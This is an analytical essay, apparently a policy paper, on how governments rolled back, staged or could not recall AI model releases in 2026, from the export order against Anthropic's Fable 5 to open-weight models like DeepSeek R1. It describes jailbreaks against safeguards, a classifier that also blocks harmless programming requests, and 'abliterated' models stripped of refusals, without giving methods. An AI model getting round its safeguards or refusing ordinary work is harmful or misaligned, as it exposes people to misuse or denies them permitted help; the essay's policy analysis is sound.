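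Rozenshtein still considered the authority plausible on its face. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research institute, told Herrera and Nolan that it was on "very shaky legal ground". On 23 June the company Legion Legaltech sued, arguing that access is not a release and that the model's output is informational material, which a related law protects from such controls. The department lifted the order a week later.

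Anthropic complied the same night even though the government might have lost in court. Unlike Uber, it faced a national authority that had threatened criminal penalties. The dispute would also have continued while it prepared to sell shares to the public. A government can therefore use a disputed legal power to force a rollback if complying immediately is much safer for the developer than winning in court later.

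### What officials asked for and what Anthropic refused

Anthropic says that for weeks before the launch, the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute, outside organisations and its own staff tried to break Fable 5's safeguards, for thousands of hours in total. It says nobody found a "universal" jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of forbidden abilities. At launch, Anthropic said people would probably find narrower ones. A source close to the company told Axios that Anthropic had notified the government of the 9 June launch date several times and that the government did not object.

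The officials' account begins on Thursday night. NDTV's *Inside 24-Hour Talks That Led White House To Act Against Anthropic's AI*, which summarises reporting by Politico, says that Bessent, Lutnick and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, spent about 24 hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model voluntarily. David Sacks, a White House AI adviser, wrote that officials had asked the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the fault or remove the model, and that "Dario refused". Someone familiar with the government's thinking complained to Axios of a "lack of seriousness" and said that nothing would have happened if the company had moved to fix the problem or pause access.

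The accounts of the launch differ less than they seem to. None of the detailed versions mentions an official asking Anthropic before 9 June to hold Fable 5 back. The request to stop came after Amazon's report, when the model was already public. But Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls before the launch. If that's right, part of the government objected and nobody told the company, so both sides may be honestly describing what they knew.

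Accounts of the Friday conflict more sharply. *Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* (2026), a Politico report, quotes officials as saying that Amodei asked for more time and information but made no commitment to pull the model, and that Bessent told him he was making a "bad decision". A request for time will sound like a refusal to an official who wants the model down within 90 minutes, but reasonable to a company that has received no written evidence. The officials' own account therefore supports "he didn't agree" better than it supports a flat "no".

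The seriousness of the jailbreak matters more for judging the order than who said what on the telephone. Anthropic later tested several weaker models, including competitors', and reported that they could find the same flaws that Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to identify. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, read Amazon's report and thought the government's response was far out of proportion to its contents. She got the report from Anthropic, but she is an outside specialist. Sacks, by contrast, described the result as enabling the "operability of a cyber weapon".

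An administration official told Axios that other companies' models did not worry the government because they were less capable than Mythos. On this view, a hole in Fable 5's safeguards matters even if weaker models can do the same things, because it might expose abilities that no weaker model has. Anthropic replies that this jailbreak exposed no such abilities. The government has published nothing that would settle the matter. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) says officials reportedly also suspected that a group linked to China had used the same jailbreak, but the source of that suspicion is unclear and Anthropic says the White House never raised it.

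### Hundreds of millions of users

On the night of the shutdown, Anthropic wrote that a narrow potential jailbreak should not be cause for recalling a model "deployed to hundreds of millions of people". Citing the number of users emphasizes how many people a rollback would disrupt, but those same people are exposed to any flaw in the model.

The figure is also weak evidence of dependence. Fable 5 had been public for only three days, so "deployed to" can only mean that this many people were able to use it. Few of them can have reorganised their work around it in that time, and they could go back to the older Claude models. Unlike the ministry in the AI tutor example, the government acted before much dependence could build up, which must have made the rollback much easier to order.

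Some users already depended on Fable 5. When access ended, developers found that automated work had stopped partway through, and companies hurried to switch to rival models, including cheaper Chinese ones, as Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* points to one way such dependence can form quickly. Many businesses connect their software to a developer's models and set it to adopt the newest version automatically, so they can come to rely on a new model on the day of its release without anyone having decided to.

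Anthropic had also included Fable 5 at no extra cost in several paid subscriptions until 22 June. That would have created a group of users with a reason to support keeping it available, but any introductory offer would do the same, so, like Uber's fare cuts, it is weak evidence of a plan to influence regulators.

Anthropic's other argument was better. The company said that if the government recalled every model with a narrow jailbreak, no developer could release anything, because perfect resistance to jailbreaks does not appear to be possible. This is an objection to the standard the government seemed to be applying, and it would have been just as strong if Fable 5 had had only a thousand users.

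Security professionals made a related case in an open letter to Lutnick and Cairncross. The signatories, led by Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, asked the government to lift the order, arguing that it had taken the best models away from defenders without any real risk to justify it. Defense One (2026) counted more than 30 signatories, including people from Adobe, Nvidia and Zoom, while The Next Web's *100 cybersecurity experts say banning Fable 5 hurts defenders more than hackers* put the number at about 100, so the list was probably still growing.

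The letter's signatories say that defenders have lost their best tools, but also, as SC Media reported, that models of this class are "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws and that other models could do what the jailbreak allowed. These claims are in tension, because if other models are close substitutes, defenders lost little, and if Fable 5 was much better, the government had more reason to worry about its safeguards. Both claims can be true if the jailbreak unlocked only abilities that other models share and Fable 5 was superior in other ways, which is roughly what Stamos argued. Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026) quotes him as saying that only the restricted Mythos models could carry an attack through by themselves.

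The signatories behaved much like a constituency. They used the product, or spoke for people who did, and asked for it back within days. Unlike Uber's riders in Virginia, they offered a technical judgement that officials could check, and there is no sign that Anthropic wrote to them asking for help, although it did share Amazon's report with Moussouris.

Nolan quotes politicians in France and Britain who concluded from the shutdown that their countries should depend less on American AI. Foreign users can't vote in American elections, but they can switch to other suppliers. Rozenshtein thought the government wanted a quick settlement partly because a long ban might shake confidence in the whole American industry.

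It is hard to tell how much the pressure achieved. Sacks wrote on the first weekend, before the letter could have had any effect, that the administration wanted Fable 5 back on sale as soon as possible. The controls then lasted another two weeks and ended only after Anthropic changed its safeguards. Users seem to have had more influence on how long the government was willing to keep the model offline than on whether it acted at all.

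### The terms of the return

Herrera and Nolan cite press accounts that officials at first insisted on safeguards nobody could bypass, which many specialists consider impossible for any current model. The eventual settlement required less. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), a new classifier, a smaller AI system that monitors conversations and blocks dangerous requests, stops the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 per cent of the time. It also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming. Anthropic says that researchers at the Commerce Department's own Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which evaluates advanced models, tested the safeguards from before and after the change and found both extraordinarily strong.

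Anthropic also made four commitments about its work with the government:

- For models that materially advance abilities relevant to national security, it will give officials expanded early access to the model and its safeguards, so that they can test both before a broad release.
- It will notify the government of significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, and share the new safeguards for independent testing.
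- It will assign staff and computing power to joint research.
- It will work with the government and competitors towards a shared, voluntary standard for security and evaluation.

Access before release is the most important of these. But Anthropic had already been testing models with the government before release for nearly two years, and a voluntary promise to expand that testing leaves the company free to launch over an official's objection. Amodei had also argued in an essay that month that the government should have the power to block dangerous models, so the company partly wanted what it was conceding. It lost about 18 days of sales, some customers' trust and any ease it had felt about launching without explicit approval. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the result a fragile truce.

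The government gave up the licence requirement, but it gained the classifier and showed other developers how fast it could act. One person familiar with the events told Axios that the order amounted to a "de-facto licensing regime". *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that by the time the controls ended, the government had also asked OpenAI to limit its new model, GPT-5.6, to vetted partners.

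In July, Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs the Bureau of Industry and Security, answered questions about the order at a hearing of the House Committee on Foreign Affairs. According to S&P Global (2026), he said that other departments had not reviewed the letter and did not need to. Asked about Jassy's reported warning, he said that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's evaluation of the risks. When members pressed him on whether his bureau had done that evaluation, he said it was CAISI's job. His answer is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's report of what CAISI concluded, unless the centre's researchers changed their minds in June or officials gave more weight to other evidence.

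Members of both parties were uneasy. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, objected to making policy through private letters to single companies, and Keith Self, a Republican, asked whether Congress should be scrutinising the bureau's policies instead of paying for more enforcement. Ami Bera, a Democrat, asked what would compel the next developer to cooperate. Kessler answered that companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the voluntary path in the president's June executive order. Under that order, developers can show the government a model up to 30 days before release.

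Whether that threat deters anyone depends partly on what follows a rollback. In the model of the developer's choice, a withdrawn product stays withdrawn, but Fable 5 was restored. If a suspension of this kind leaves a developer with 80 of the 100 it would otherwise have gained, releasing first yields at least 80 however likely a suspension is, compared with 45 from waiting. A developer sure of getting its product back would therefore always release first. Kessler's warning has force mainly because developers can't be sure of that. On 12 June Anthropic did not know whether the suspension would last 18 days or a year, and the next company won't know how long its own will last.

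### Whether Fable 5 was a fait accompli

There is little evidence that Anthropic meant the launch to bind the government. The company gave notice of the date, let officials test the safeguards and had withheld the earlier Mythos model from the public. On 28 May, before the executive order appeared, it had also announced that it expected to release models of this class within weeks.

The timing leaves some room for doubt. Anthropic had worked with officials for weeks as they developed the approach in the order, so it knew a framework for testing before release was coming, and it launched a week after the order without waiting for that framework. The Washington Post also reported that, after officials had approved a list of 111 organisations for access to Mythos, Anthropic told them it had added about 50 more. Adding to an approved list and reporting it afterwards is closer to a fait accompli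 than the launch of Fable 5 was.

Once officials objected, Anthropic did behave as the idea predicts. It kept the model up through the 90-minute deadline, and after complying it cited the number of users in its argument. That resembles Uber's conduct after New York's mayor acted against it, though Anthropic made its case in a blog post and did not mobilize its customers against anyone. If this was an attempt to rely on the installed base, it failed because the model ran on servers Anthropic could switch off and the order came too early for many people to depend on the model.

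The release was easy to reverse, as with any hosted model, but only partly observable. Everyone could see that Fable 5 was on the market, but the government learned of the disputed weakness only because researchers at Amazon, an investor, happened to look for it and Amazon's chief executive happened to be on a call. Had Amazon told only Anthropic, officials might have heard about the jailbreak months later, when far more businesses were using the model.

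The government's conduct fits the definition at least as well, since it acted alone on a doubtful legal basis and resisting would have been costly. Anthropic could have gone to court, but it would have had to keep its newest models offline while the case ran or risk prosecution. It chose to negotiate, and the department withdrew the order before any court had to decide whether access is an export. Officials had said from the first weekend that they wanted Fable 5 back, so they were not trying to keep it off the market. But they retained the commitments, as well as the power that Kessler described to Congress. In September Anthropic followed the same pattern with its next versions. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that Fable 5.1 was open to everyone and Mythos 5.1 was limited to vetted partners.

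## Limited releases: Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.6

Anthropic's division between a public Fable and a restricted Mythos goes back to 7 April 2026, when it announced Claude Mythos Preview and gave access only to organisations it had selected. It released Fable 5 two months later. By the autumn, OpenAI and Google were also giving their strongest models to a few customers before everyone else. A staged release can give a regulator time to examine a model while hardly anyone depends on it. It can also gradually commit the regulator, if each stage makes the next one harder to refuse.

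### Who got Mythos Preview

According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), Mythos Preview could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. Within a few weeks, the company's staff used it to find thousands of previously unknown flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, had gone unnoticed for 27 years.

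Attackers could use the same abilities, so Anthropic wanted the people who maintain important software to find its weaknesses first. Anthropic gave the model to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the bank JPMorganChase, so they could check their own systems. It also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, and promised up to $100 million in free use.

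Anthropic had no plans to put Claude Mythos Preview on general sale. But it wrote in the announcement that it eventually wanted customers to use models of this class at scale, and that it would first test new safeguards on a less dangerous model. The company was therefore open from the start that it meant the restricted stage to lead to a wider one.

On 2 June, Anthropic announced in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that it was adding about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, many of them in power, water and healthcare. It estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations would probably need the most advanced security tools, and that many other companies would have models like Mythos within 6 to 12 months. It also wrote that it had not yet developed the safeguards that general access required, and that to its knowledge no other developer had either. Seven days later it released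 Fable 5 to the public. Either the company finished the safeguards that week, or it decided that blocking most dangerous requests was enough for a public version. An official who relied on the 2 June announcement would have expected a later public release.

### Regulators without access

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, was among the first organisations outside the United States to test Mythos Preview. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* reported that the European Commission still had no access by May, after four or five meetings with Anthropic. When a journalist asked whether the Commission had requested access, its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, avoided the question. He also gave no details of how the Commission would protect a model that could become a security risk in the wrong hands.

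OpenAI approached the Commission and offered access to GPT-5.5 Cyber, its model for security work. Regnier called this an "ideal outcome" for the Anthropic talks too. The offer would let officials follow how OpenAI deployed the model, but it was voluntary and gave them no right to access the next one.

The Commission's usual threat, ordering a company to take a product off the EU market, gave it almost no leverage over Anthropic. ECO's *Meses depois do lançamento, Anthropic disponibiliza Mythos à União Europeia* (2026), a Portuguese news report, notes that the company's first group of vetted users included no EU organisation. Europeans still faced much of the risk, because they were running the operating systems and browsers in which Mythos had found flaws. To judge the model's abilities, the Commission depended on accounts by Anthropic and the few who had tried it.

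In late May, Anthropic proposed giving ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, access to Mythos. According to Business Standard, the two sides then argued for months about the type and extent of access, and US restrictions on foreign use of Mythos caused further delay. On 10 September the Commission confirmed that ENISA was testing Mythos 5. By then Anthropic had a newer version, Mythos 5.1, which ENISA did not get. The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026) reports that ENISA had already received OpenAI's models, including its flagship, GPT-6 Astra.

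Britain's position got worse over the same months. AISI had tested the predecessor of Mythos 5.1, but that gave it no right to test the new model, and it did not do so before the release. ECO cites a Financial Times report in which a government source described anxiety that this might be "a sign of what's to come". Anthropic declined to comment on the European talks, and the reports don't establish why it left AISI out. The White House's earlier restrictions may have made the company cautious about foreign bodies, or it may have been in a hurry.

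### The June order and the GPT-5.6 preview

The limited release of Mythos helped prompt an executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June. Mondaq's *New executive order sets voluntary framework for AI oversight and cybersecurity*, a law-firm analysis, names Mythos and GPT-5.5 Cyber as the catalyst. Trump had planned to sign a broader version on 21 May but postponed it after calls from David Sacks and other technology leaders, according to *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats* (Mitchell, 2026).

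The order, which the government printed in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary review. The director of the National Security Agency would use classified tests of hacking ability to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". A developer could then do three things:

- ask the government whether a model under development is covered;
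- give officials access to a covered model for up to 30 days before it goes to any other trusted partner;
- choose those trusted partners together with the government.

The last of these resembles Project Glasswing, except that officials also take part in the selection. Anthropic had shown how to release a dangerous model to defenders first before the government had its own procedure, and the order followed that pattern. The order also rules out using this section to create a mandatory licence.

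Even a willing developer had reasons to worry about the arrangement. WSGR Data Advisor (2026), a law firm's publication, pointed out that agencies will share their assessments only "as appropriate", that the order sets no deadline for their replies, and that a developer can do little to contest a designation based on classified tests. Still, OpenAI announced within days that it would take part (Dent, 2026).

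In the last week of June, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that the government had asked the company to give GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners first. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT 5.6 rollout now requires US government approval* reports that officials would approve access "on a customer by customer basis" during this preview. Altman hoped for a wider release a couple of weeks later. *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026) describes the request as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company in advance to restrict a launch.

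Approving each customer went further than the order, under which a company that volunteered to choose partners jointly with the government could still, in principle, choose one the government disliked. It came close to the licence that the order ruled out. It was also unclear which officials had to agree. The request came out of talks with the Office of the National Cyber Director and the White House science office, but after OpenAI had shared its plans with senior officials, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick phoned Altman and warned him not to proceed without approval from more agencies.

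Lutnick's letter was still keeping Fable 5 offline at the time, so OpenAI could see what might happen if it refused. Altman told staff that the arrangement was "not our preferred long term model" but accepted it. OpenAI made GPT-5.6 generally available on 9 July, about two weeks after Altman's announcement to staff.

### Why the stages gave officials control

Once a model has millions of users, a regulator can stop it only by taking it away from them. During a preview, the regulator only has to withhold approval from a company that has never used the model. That company may be annoyed, but its work doesn't stop, so the refusal causes almost no disruption. Delay also favours the regulator, because the developer loses sales every week that officials take to decide.

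The earlier model of the developer's choice shows why OpenAI might accept this. Suppose it put the chance of approval at 95 per cent and expected a two-week delay to reduce its gain from 100 to 97. Waiting is then worth about 92 (0.95 × 97). If a suspension like Fable 5's would leave OpenAI with 80, releasing first is worth 100 − 20x, where x is the chance of a suspension. Waiting is better if x is above about 0.39. A competitor's model was offline that month, so OpenAI could easily have estimated a higher chance than that.

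A slow review would change whether OpenAI should wait. If waiting reduced the gain by 15 per cent instead of 3, OpenAI should wait only if it thought a suspension at least 96 per cent likely. Officials therefore keep this kind of control only if they review quickly, which limits how much they can test.

The preview resembled Koh and Sanguanmoo's adaptive speed limit. But their cap on scale depends on evidence about the technology, and officials published no test that GPT-5.6 had to pass. Officials also probably could not learn much from the customers they approved, because vetted companies are the users least likely to attempt a cyberattack or share a jailbreak. A preview can show, for example, that a model breaks a company's software, but misuse by the public mostly appears after the public has access. Testing by the government's own specialists can fill part of that gap if they have enough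 time.

### The framework and the releases that followed

The White House announced in early August that it had completed the framework by the order's deadline. According to The Next Web, the White House would not disclose what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reported that only companies that might take part would learn the details. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a research institute, objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

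One argument for secrecy is that a published list of tests would help a developer train a model to stay just under the threshold. But secrecy also prevents outsiders from telling whether officials apply the same standard to every company. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* added that companies the government had not briefed might have to decide whether to join without knowing the terms. Semafor expected the framework to mirror the evaluations already under way. If so, the government settled the practice in June and July and wrote the rule around it afterwards, presenting itself with the kind of fait accompli that a developer might present to a regulator.

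OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra to a limited set of organisations on 3 September and planned to add paying ChatGPT users within days. It restricted the model's strongest hacking abilities for longer, and Axios reported that only a small group of testers would have the full cyber capabilities. Anthropic's later comparison of competing models lists a separate model, GPT-6 Cyber, for security tasks and Astra for most others.

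Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September, at first restricting access to its own teams and to partners in its Fairwind programme, which vets organisations for defensive security work. Business Today's *Gemini 4 Argon is built for longer work tasks* says partners may not resell or share their access, and that Google had set no date for a public release. Voice of Sikkim's *Google Gemini 4 Argon Unveiled* says Google was taking part in the government's voluntary review. A product manager said the phased start gave the company more confidence and put the model in defenders' hands early. Two weeks later Google opened Argon to paying developers, businesses and subscribers worldwide, as Digital Trends' *Gemini 4 Argon is finally available for developers, businesses, and paid users* reported, but free users still had to wait.

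Nobody outside Google can say whether the two weeks led to any changes in the model. Google had said from the start that paying customers would get access next, so the release to vetted partners may have been a test the model could fail, or only the first stage of a planned rollout. The same uncertainty applies to GPT-5.6, which reached the public almost exactly when Altman had hoped.

Restrictions on particular abilities have lasted much longer. In November, seven months after Mythos Preview, Anthropic still had not opened its strongest hacking tools to everyone. According to its *Claude Mythos 5.2*, only vetted organisations could use that model, while the public got the same underlying model as Fable 5.2, with safeguards that step in on risky tasks.

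Limited access to Claude Mythos began as an emergency measure, but Mythos has become a regular product for a specialised market. The list of vetted organisations grew from about 50 to about 200 by June, and on 6 October Anthropic opened a three-tier programme to which security teams can apply. The price per million input tokens (the units of text that a model processes) has fallen from $25 for Mythos Preview to $8 for Mythos 5.2.

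Federal oversight remained voluntary. On 29 September, six technology companies signed a White House accord promising internal controls and outside audits. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) described the accord as a turn towards lighter regulation than the June order. President Trump also created a "Super Intelligence Force", whose report on AI's risks and opportunities is due around the start of February 2027. By late November, bills in Congress to require testing before deployment had not become law, according to a summary of an article by the lawyer Jonathan Tam, while California and other states had moved ahead with binding rules.

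Anthropic has proposed limits on the government's power to block releases. Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill* describes a draft, obtained by Politico, that would let the government block a release only if the danger was both imminent and foreseeable, and grave enough to leave over 50 people dead or badly hurt or to do damage worth more than $1 billion. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal judge, and no other agency could stop a model on its own.

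Such a law would still let officials ask for a staged release, but companies would have much less reason to agree. OpenAI accepted the GPT-5.6 preview while a letter from one department was keeping a competitor's model offline. Under the draft, Lutnick's letter would not have had the same effect.

### Time or commitment

The case for releasing a model in stages is strongest when nobody yet knows how harmful it is. In the earlier model of the regulator's choice, officials need a stronger belief in the harm to justify a rollback as the number of users grows. A regulator with moderate worries may therefore be justified in stopping a product while it has few users, but not after a full launch. A limited release keeps the number of users small, so the regulator can still choose to stop the product for as long as the stage lasts.

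The benefit depends on what officials do with the time. AISI used its access to test Mythos, but the Commission spent the same spring trying to get access. Two weeks may be enough to try known attacks on a model's safeguards, but it is too short to see how people come to rely on the model. If a stage ends on a fixed date regardless of what the tests find, regulators get little more than advance notice of the launch.

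There is less evidence than one might expect for the opposite reading, that each stage creates customers who press for the next. Glasswing partners already had Mythos, so they had no obvious reason to campaign for a public release, and some may have preferred to keep the advantage. Pressure came mostly from people without access. Brussels lobbied for it, and the security specialists who wrote to Lutnick in June wanted a public model back. Anthropic itself argued for wider access on behalf of the hundreds of thousands of organisations that lacked it.

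A limited release can therefore weaken a regulator's position even if few users come to depend on the model. The Commission entered the talks needing something from a company it might one day have to restrain, which made threatening that company awkward. Those who do have access may also come to depend on it heavily. If a water company writes and checks its security patches with Mythos, taking the model away would matter far more than ending one ordinary subscription.

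Staged releases also leave more of the newest technology inside the companies that build it. The commentator Andrew Curran argued in June that a staggered release slows only what developers can sell, and that the gap between their own models and the public's would steadily widen. The blogger thezvi, in *White House Will Ad Hoc Decide Who Can Individually Access GPT-5.6*, quotes him and agrees that development goes on as before, but expects the public to stay a fixed amount behind. That holds if delays stay the same, since a two-month review of every model keeps the public two months behind. The gap grows if reviews get longer, or if progress speeds up so that two months makes a larger difference in capability.

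A fixed gap still matters because the developer can use its own model without waiting. When Google announced Argon, thousands of its employees were already using the model, and the company credited a team of Argon agents with freeing more than 300 tebibytes of memory in its data centres. The June order counts its 30 days back from the first release to trusted partners, so the period never applies to a model that a company uses only in-house.

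Factors that neither the developer nor the regulator controls also limit how much time a staged release can gain. Anthropic predicted in June that other companies would have models like Mythos by the middle of 2027. thezvi expected open models to reach that level within about a year, and a list of approved customers can't restrict access to a model that anyone can download.

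## Open-weight releases: DeepSeek R1 and after

A developer that publishes a model's weights can no longer withdraw the model or control who uses it, as developers did in the rollbacks and staged releases of 2026. Anthropic could cut off Fable 5 in an evening because every user needed the company's servers, but someone who has downloaded a model can keep running it without the developer. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of R1, a model it said could rival ChatGPT at much lower cost. Governments have since restricted DeepSeek's app and their own officials' use of its products, but none has taken the model out of circulation.

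### Why nobody can recall published weights

A model's weights are a set of files, and every copy works as well as the original. Other websites mirror the files, companies install them on private servers, and programmers train them further and publish the result under a new name. If the developer deleted its own files, these copies would still work. In 2023 Meta offered its Llama model only to approved researchers, but within about a week someone had posted the weights publicly.

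The developer can't fix a copy that someone else holds, either. Anthropic answered the Fable 5 jailbreak by adding a classifier on its own servers, but the user of an open-weight model decides which safeguards to keep. Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* describes "abliterated" models, which third parties have modified to remove their trained refusal of harmful requests. Many are on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models. Catherine Flick, a professor of ethics at the University of Staffordshire, says abliteration adds no new abilities but makes a model answer questions it used to refuse.

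Regulators also find it hard to track a model once people have adapted it. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on China, which jointly investigated American companies' use of Chinese models, warned that a model can pass into other products without anyone disclosing its origin. *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026) gives an example from their report. Anysphere, which makes the Cursor coding tool, built its own model on Kimi K2.5 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and programmers using Cursor have no easy way to tell.

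### What a regulator can still reach

The largest open models are hard to run at home. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* reports that Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, has at least 2 trillion parameters. At one byte per parameter, the model takes up at least 2 terabytes, which a computer must hold in fast memory to run it at a useful speed. Few people own such a machine, so most users of the largest models rent one or pay a company to run the model for them.

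Cloud providers are therefore probably the most useful place to intervene. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that controls can still work after publication, but only at the right chokepoints. A government that forbade cloud companies to host a model would quickly cut off most law-abiding businesses. It could also order a download site to delete the files, which would make new copies harder to find, or have app stores remove the developer's own app. As a buyer, it can bar its offices and contractors from using the model.

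A government can control the weights themselves only for future releases, by setting conditions before anyone has a copy. Usually only the developer's home government has that authority, so in DeepSeek's case it belongs to the Chinese government.

None of these measures can stop a criminal who already has a copy of the weights and a powerful enough computer. Dario Amodei made this point in a July 2026 post on Anthropic's website. He wrote that weights "cannot be withdrawn" once released, and that banning American businesses from using them would do nothing about misuse, because the people planning attacks are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

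### Italy's order against DeepSeek

DeepSeek released its app worldwide on 15 January 2025, and millions of people downloaded it within days. On 28 January Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, asked the company for information. DeepSeek replied the next day that it had not entered the Italian market and had no plans to, that it had removed the app from Italian stores, and that European data protection law did not apply to it. On 30 January the Garante ordered DeepSeek to immediately stop processing the personal data of people in Italy.

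The Garante's *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025* (2025) faults DeepSeek for a privacy policy that was available only in English and didn't give the legal grounds for each use of data. It also faults the company for storing the data in China and appointing no representative in the European Union. The Garante had acted against ChatGPT in much the same way in 2023.

The order applied to the "DeepSeek service", meaning what the company itself ran. Anyone in Italy who ran R1 on their own computer sent no data to DeepSeek, so the order didn't affect them. The German data protection site datenschutz notizen noted at the time that the model and its code were freely available.

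Private copies of R1 don't make the order a failure, because the Garante was worried about Italians' data reaching servers in China, and a private copy solves that problem better than any order could. The order shows how little power a regulator has over published weights, but not that this harmed Italy.

Even the service was hard to remove. The app had disappeared from Italian stores by 30 January, but the website still worked for people who had already registered. In December Italy's competition authority, AGCM (2025), was investigating whether DeepSeek warned users properly that its answers could be false. AGCM officials typed "how are you?" into the chatbot in Italian and received a reply. DeepSeek promised warnings and terms of use in Italian, and AGCM closed the case. The Star's *DeepSeek to customise namesake chatbot for Italian users following probe* (2026) reported that the authority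 could reopen the case and fine the company up to €10 million if the changes did not appear within 120 days.

The withdrawal caused almost no disruption in Italy, since DeepSeek itself removed the app after two weeks, before many people could have come to rely on it. R1 doesn't look like an attempt to present the Garante with a fait accompli. DeepSeek's claim that it had no plans for Italy is weak evidence of this, because it supported the company's argument that European law didn't apply, and AGCM found that Italians had been able to use the web version since November 2023. But AGCM recorded DeepSeek's statement that it ran no advertising campaigns in Italy, and a company that hoped to use public support against a regulator would presumably have tried to build some.

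### What other governments restricted

South Korea's data protection authority announced a halt to new downloads of DeepSeek's app in mid-February 2025, after the company admitted neglecting some of the country's privacy rules. The service became available again at the end of April, according to Insurance Journal (2026), which republished a Reuters survey of national responses. A regulator that can close its market has some power over a company that wants to operate there, even after the company has released its model's weights.

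Most other governments restricted only their own use of DeepSeek. Australia told its agencies to "remove all existing instances of DeepSeek products, applications and web services" (quoted in Digital Rights Monitor, 2026), wording broad enough to cover a privately installed copy. Taiwan, the Czech Republic and the Netherlands also barred officials from using DeepSeek, and at least four American states barred it from their own devices, according to GZERO Media. These bans are easier to enforce than a public ban because a government can inspect its own computers. A data protection commissioner in Germany went further and asked Apple and Google to remove the app from their stores.

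These measures did little to slow the spread of Chinese models, and most of them were not meant to. Uren reports that in August 2026, 60 per cent of American requests on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to different models, went to open-weight models, mostly Chinese. OpenRouter's customers are probably more sensitive to price than most businesses, so the figure may overstate open-weight models' share of American use. But it leaves out everyone who runs a model on their own servers, so the true share could be higher.

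Later harms came more from the models' capabilities than from where the data went. Ding and Anderson, in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*, cite a finding by the security company CrowdStrike that hackers had used DeepSeek's model to attack organisations in 14 countries. The House committees also describe breaches at several large South Korean banks in the autumn of 2026, in which the attacker reportedly used a hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. If the attacker had a private copy of the model, South Korea's earlier power over the app would not have helped.

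### "Already available elsewhere"

Opponents of restricting a model can argue that people would get the same abilities from another one. Anthropic used a version of this argument about the Fable 5 jailbreak. In the earlier model of the regulator's choice, this is a claim about reversibility. If people who misuse a hosted model can move to an equivalent, cutting off access prevents less harm, even if the developer shuts its own model off completely.

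The amount of harm a rollback prevents depends on how soon an equivalent open model arrives. Suppose that without a rollback a hosted model would stay in use for a year, doing harm at a steady rate, and that everyone who misuses it would switch to an open model on the day one caught up. A rollback would then prevent only the harm the hosted model would have done before that day. The table uses the same figures as before (h = 2, k = 0.5, m = 0.02).

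| Months until an open model catches up | Share of harm prevented (r) | A rollback is worthwhile below |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.25 | Never worthwhile |
| 4 | 0.33 | 8 million users |
| 6 | 0.5 | 25 million users |
| 9 | 0.75 | 50 million users |
| 12 | 1 | 75 million users |

But honest users can switch too, so they lose less from the rollback. If easy switching reduced k to 0.2 and m to 0.01, a rollback would be worthwhile with up to 30 million users, even with a lag of only three months. The argument therefore has to include substitutes for honest users as well as for criminals.

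Tom's Hardware cites an estimate by Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, that in September 2026 the best open-weight models were just over four months behind the leading closed American ones. The lag in hacking ability is similar. According to the House committees, an American developer reported that month that the newest model from Zhipu, a Chinese company also known as Z.ai, could build complete cyberattacks by itself about as well as Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April, and Zhipu published GLM-5.3, probably the model in question, in August.

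So open models caught up faster than Anthropic or thezvi had predicted in June, at least in this one ability. The committees don't name the developer, which may have had a commercial reason to stress the danger. America's standards institute, NIST, found Zhipu's model the most capable open-weight model yet for cyberattacks, but that finding compares it only with other open models, not with Mythos.

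An average lag can also be misleading about a particular ability. Kimi K3 beat leading American models on some benchmarks in July, but The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions* noted that it was far behind them on tests of hacking. It would have been wrong to claim in July that hacking ability like Mythos's was already free to download, though by September the claim was much closer to the truth.

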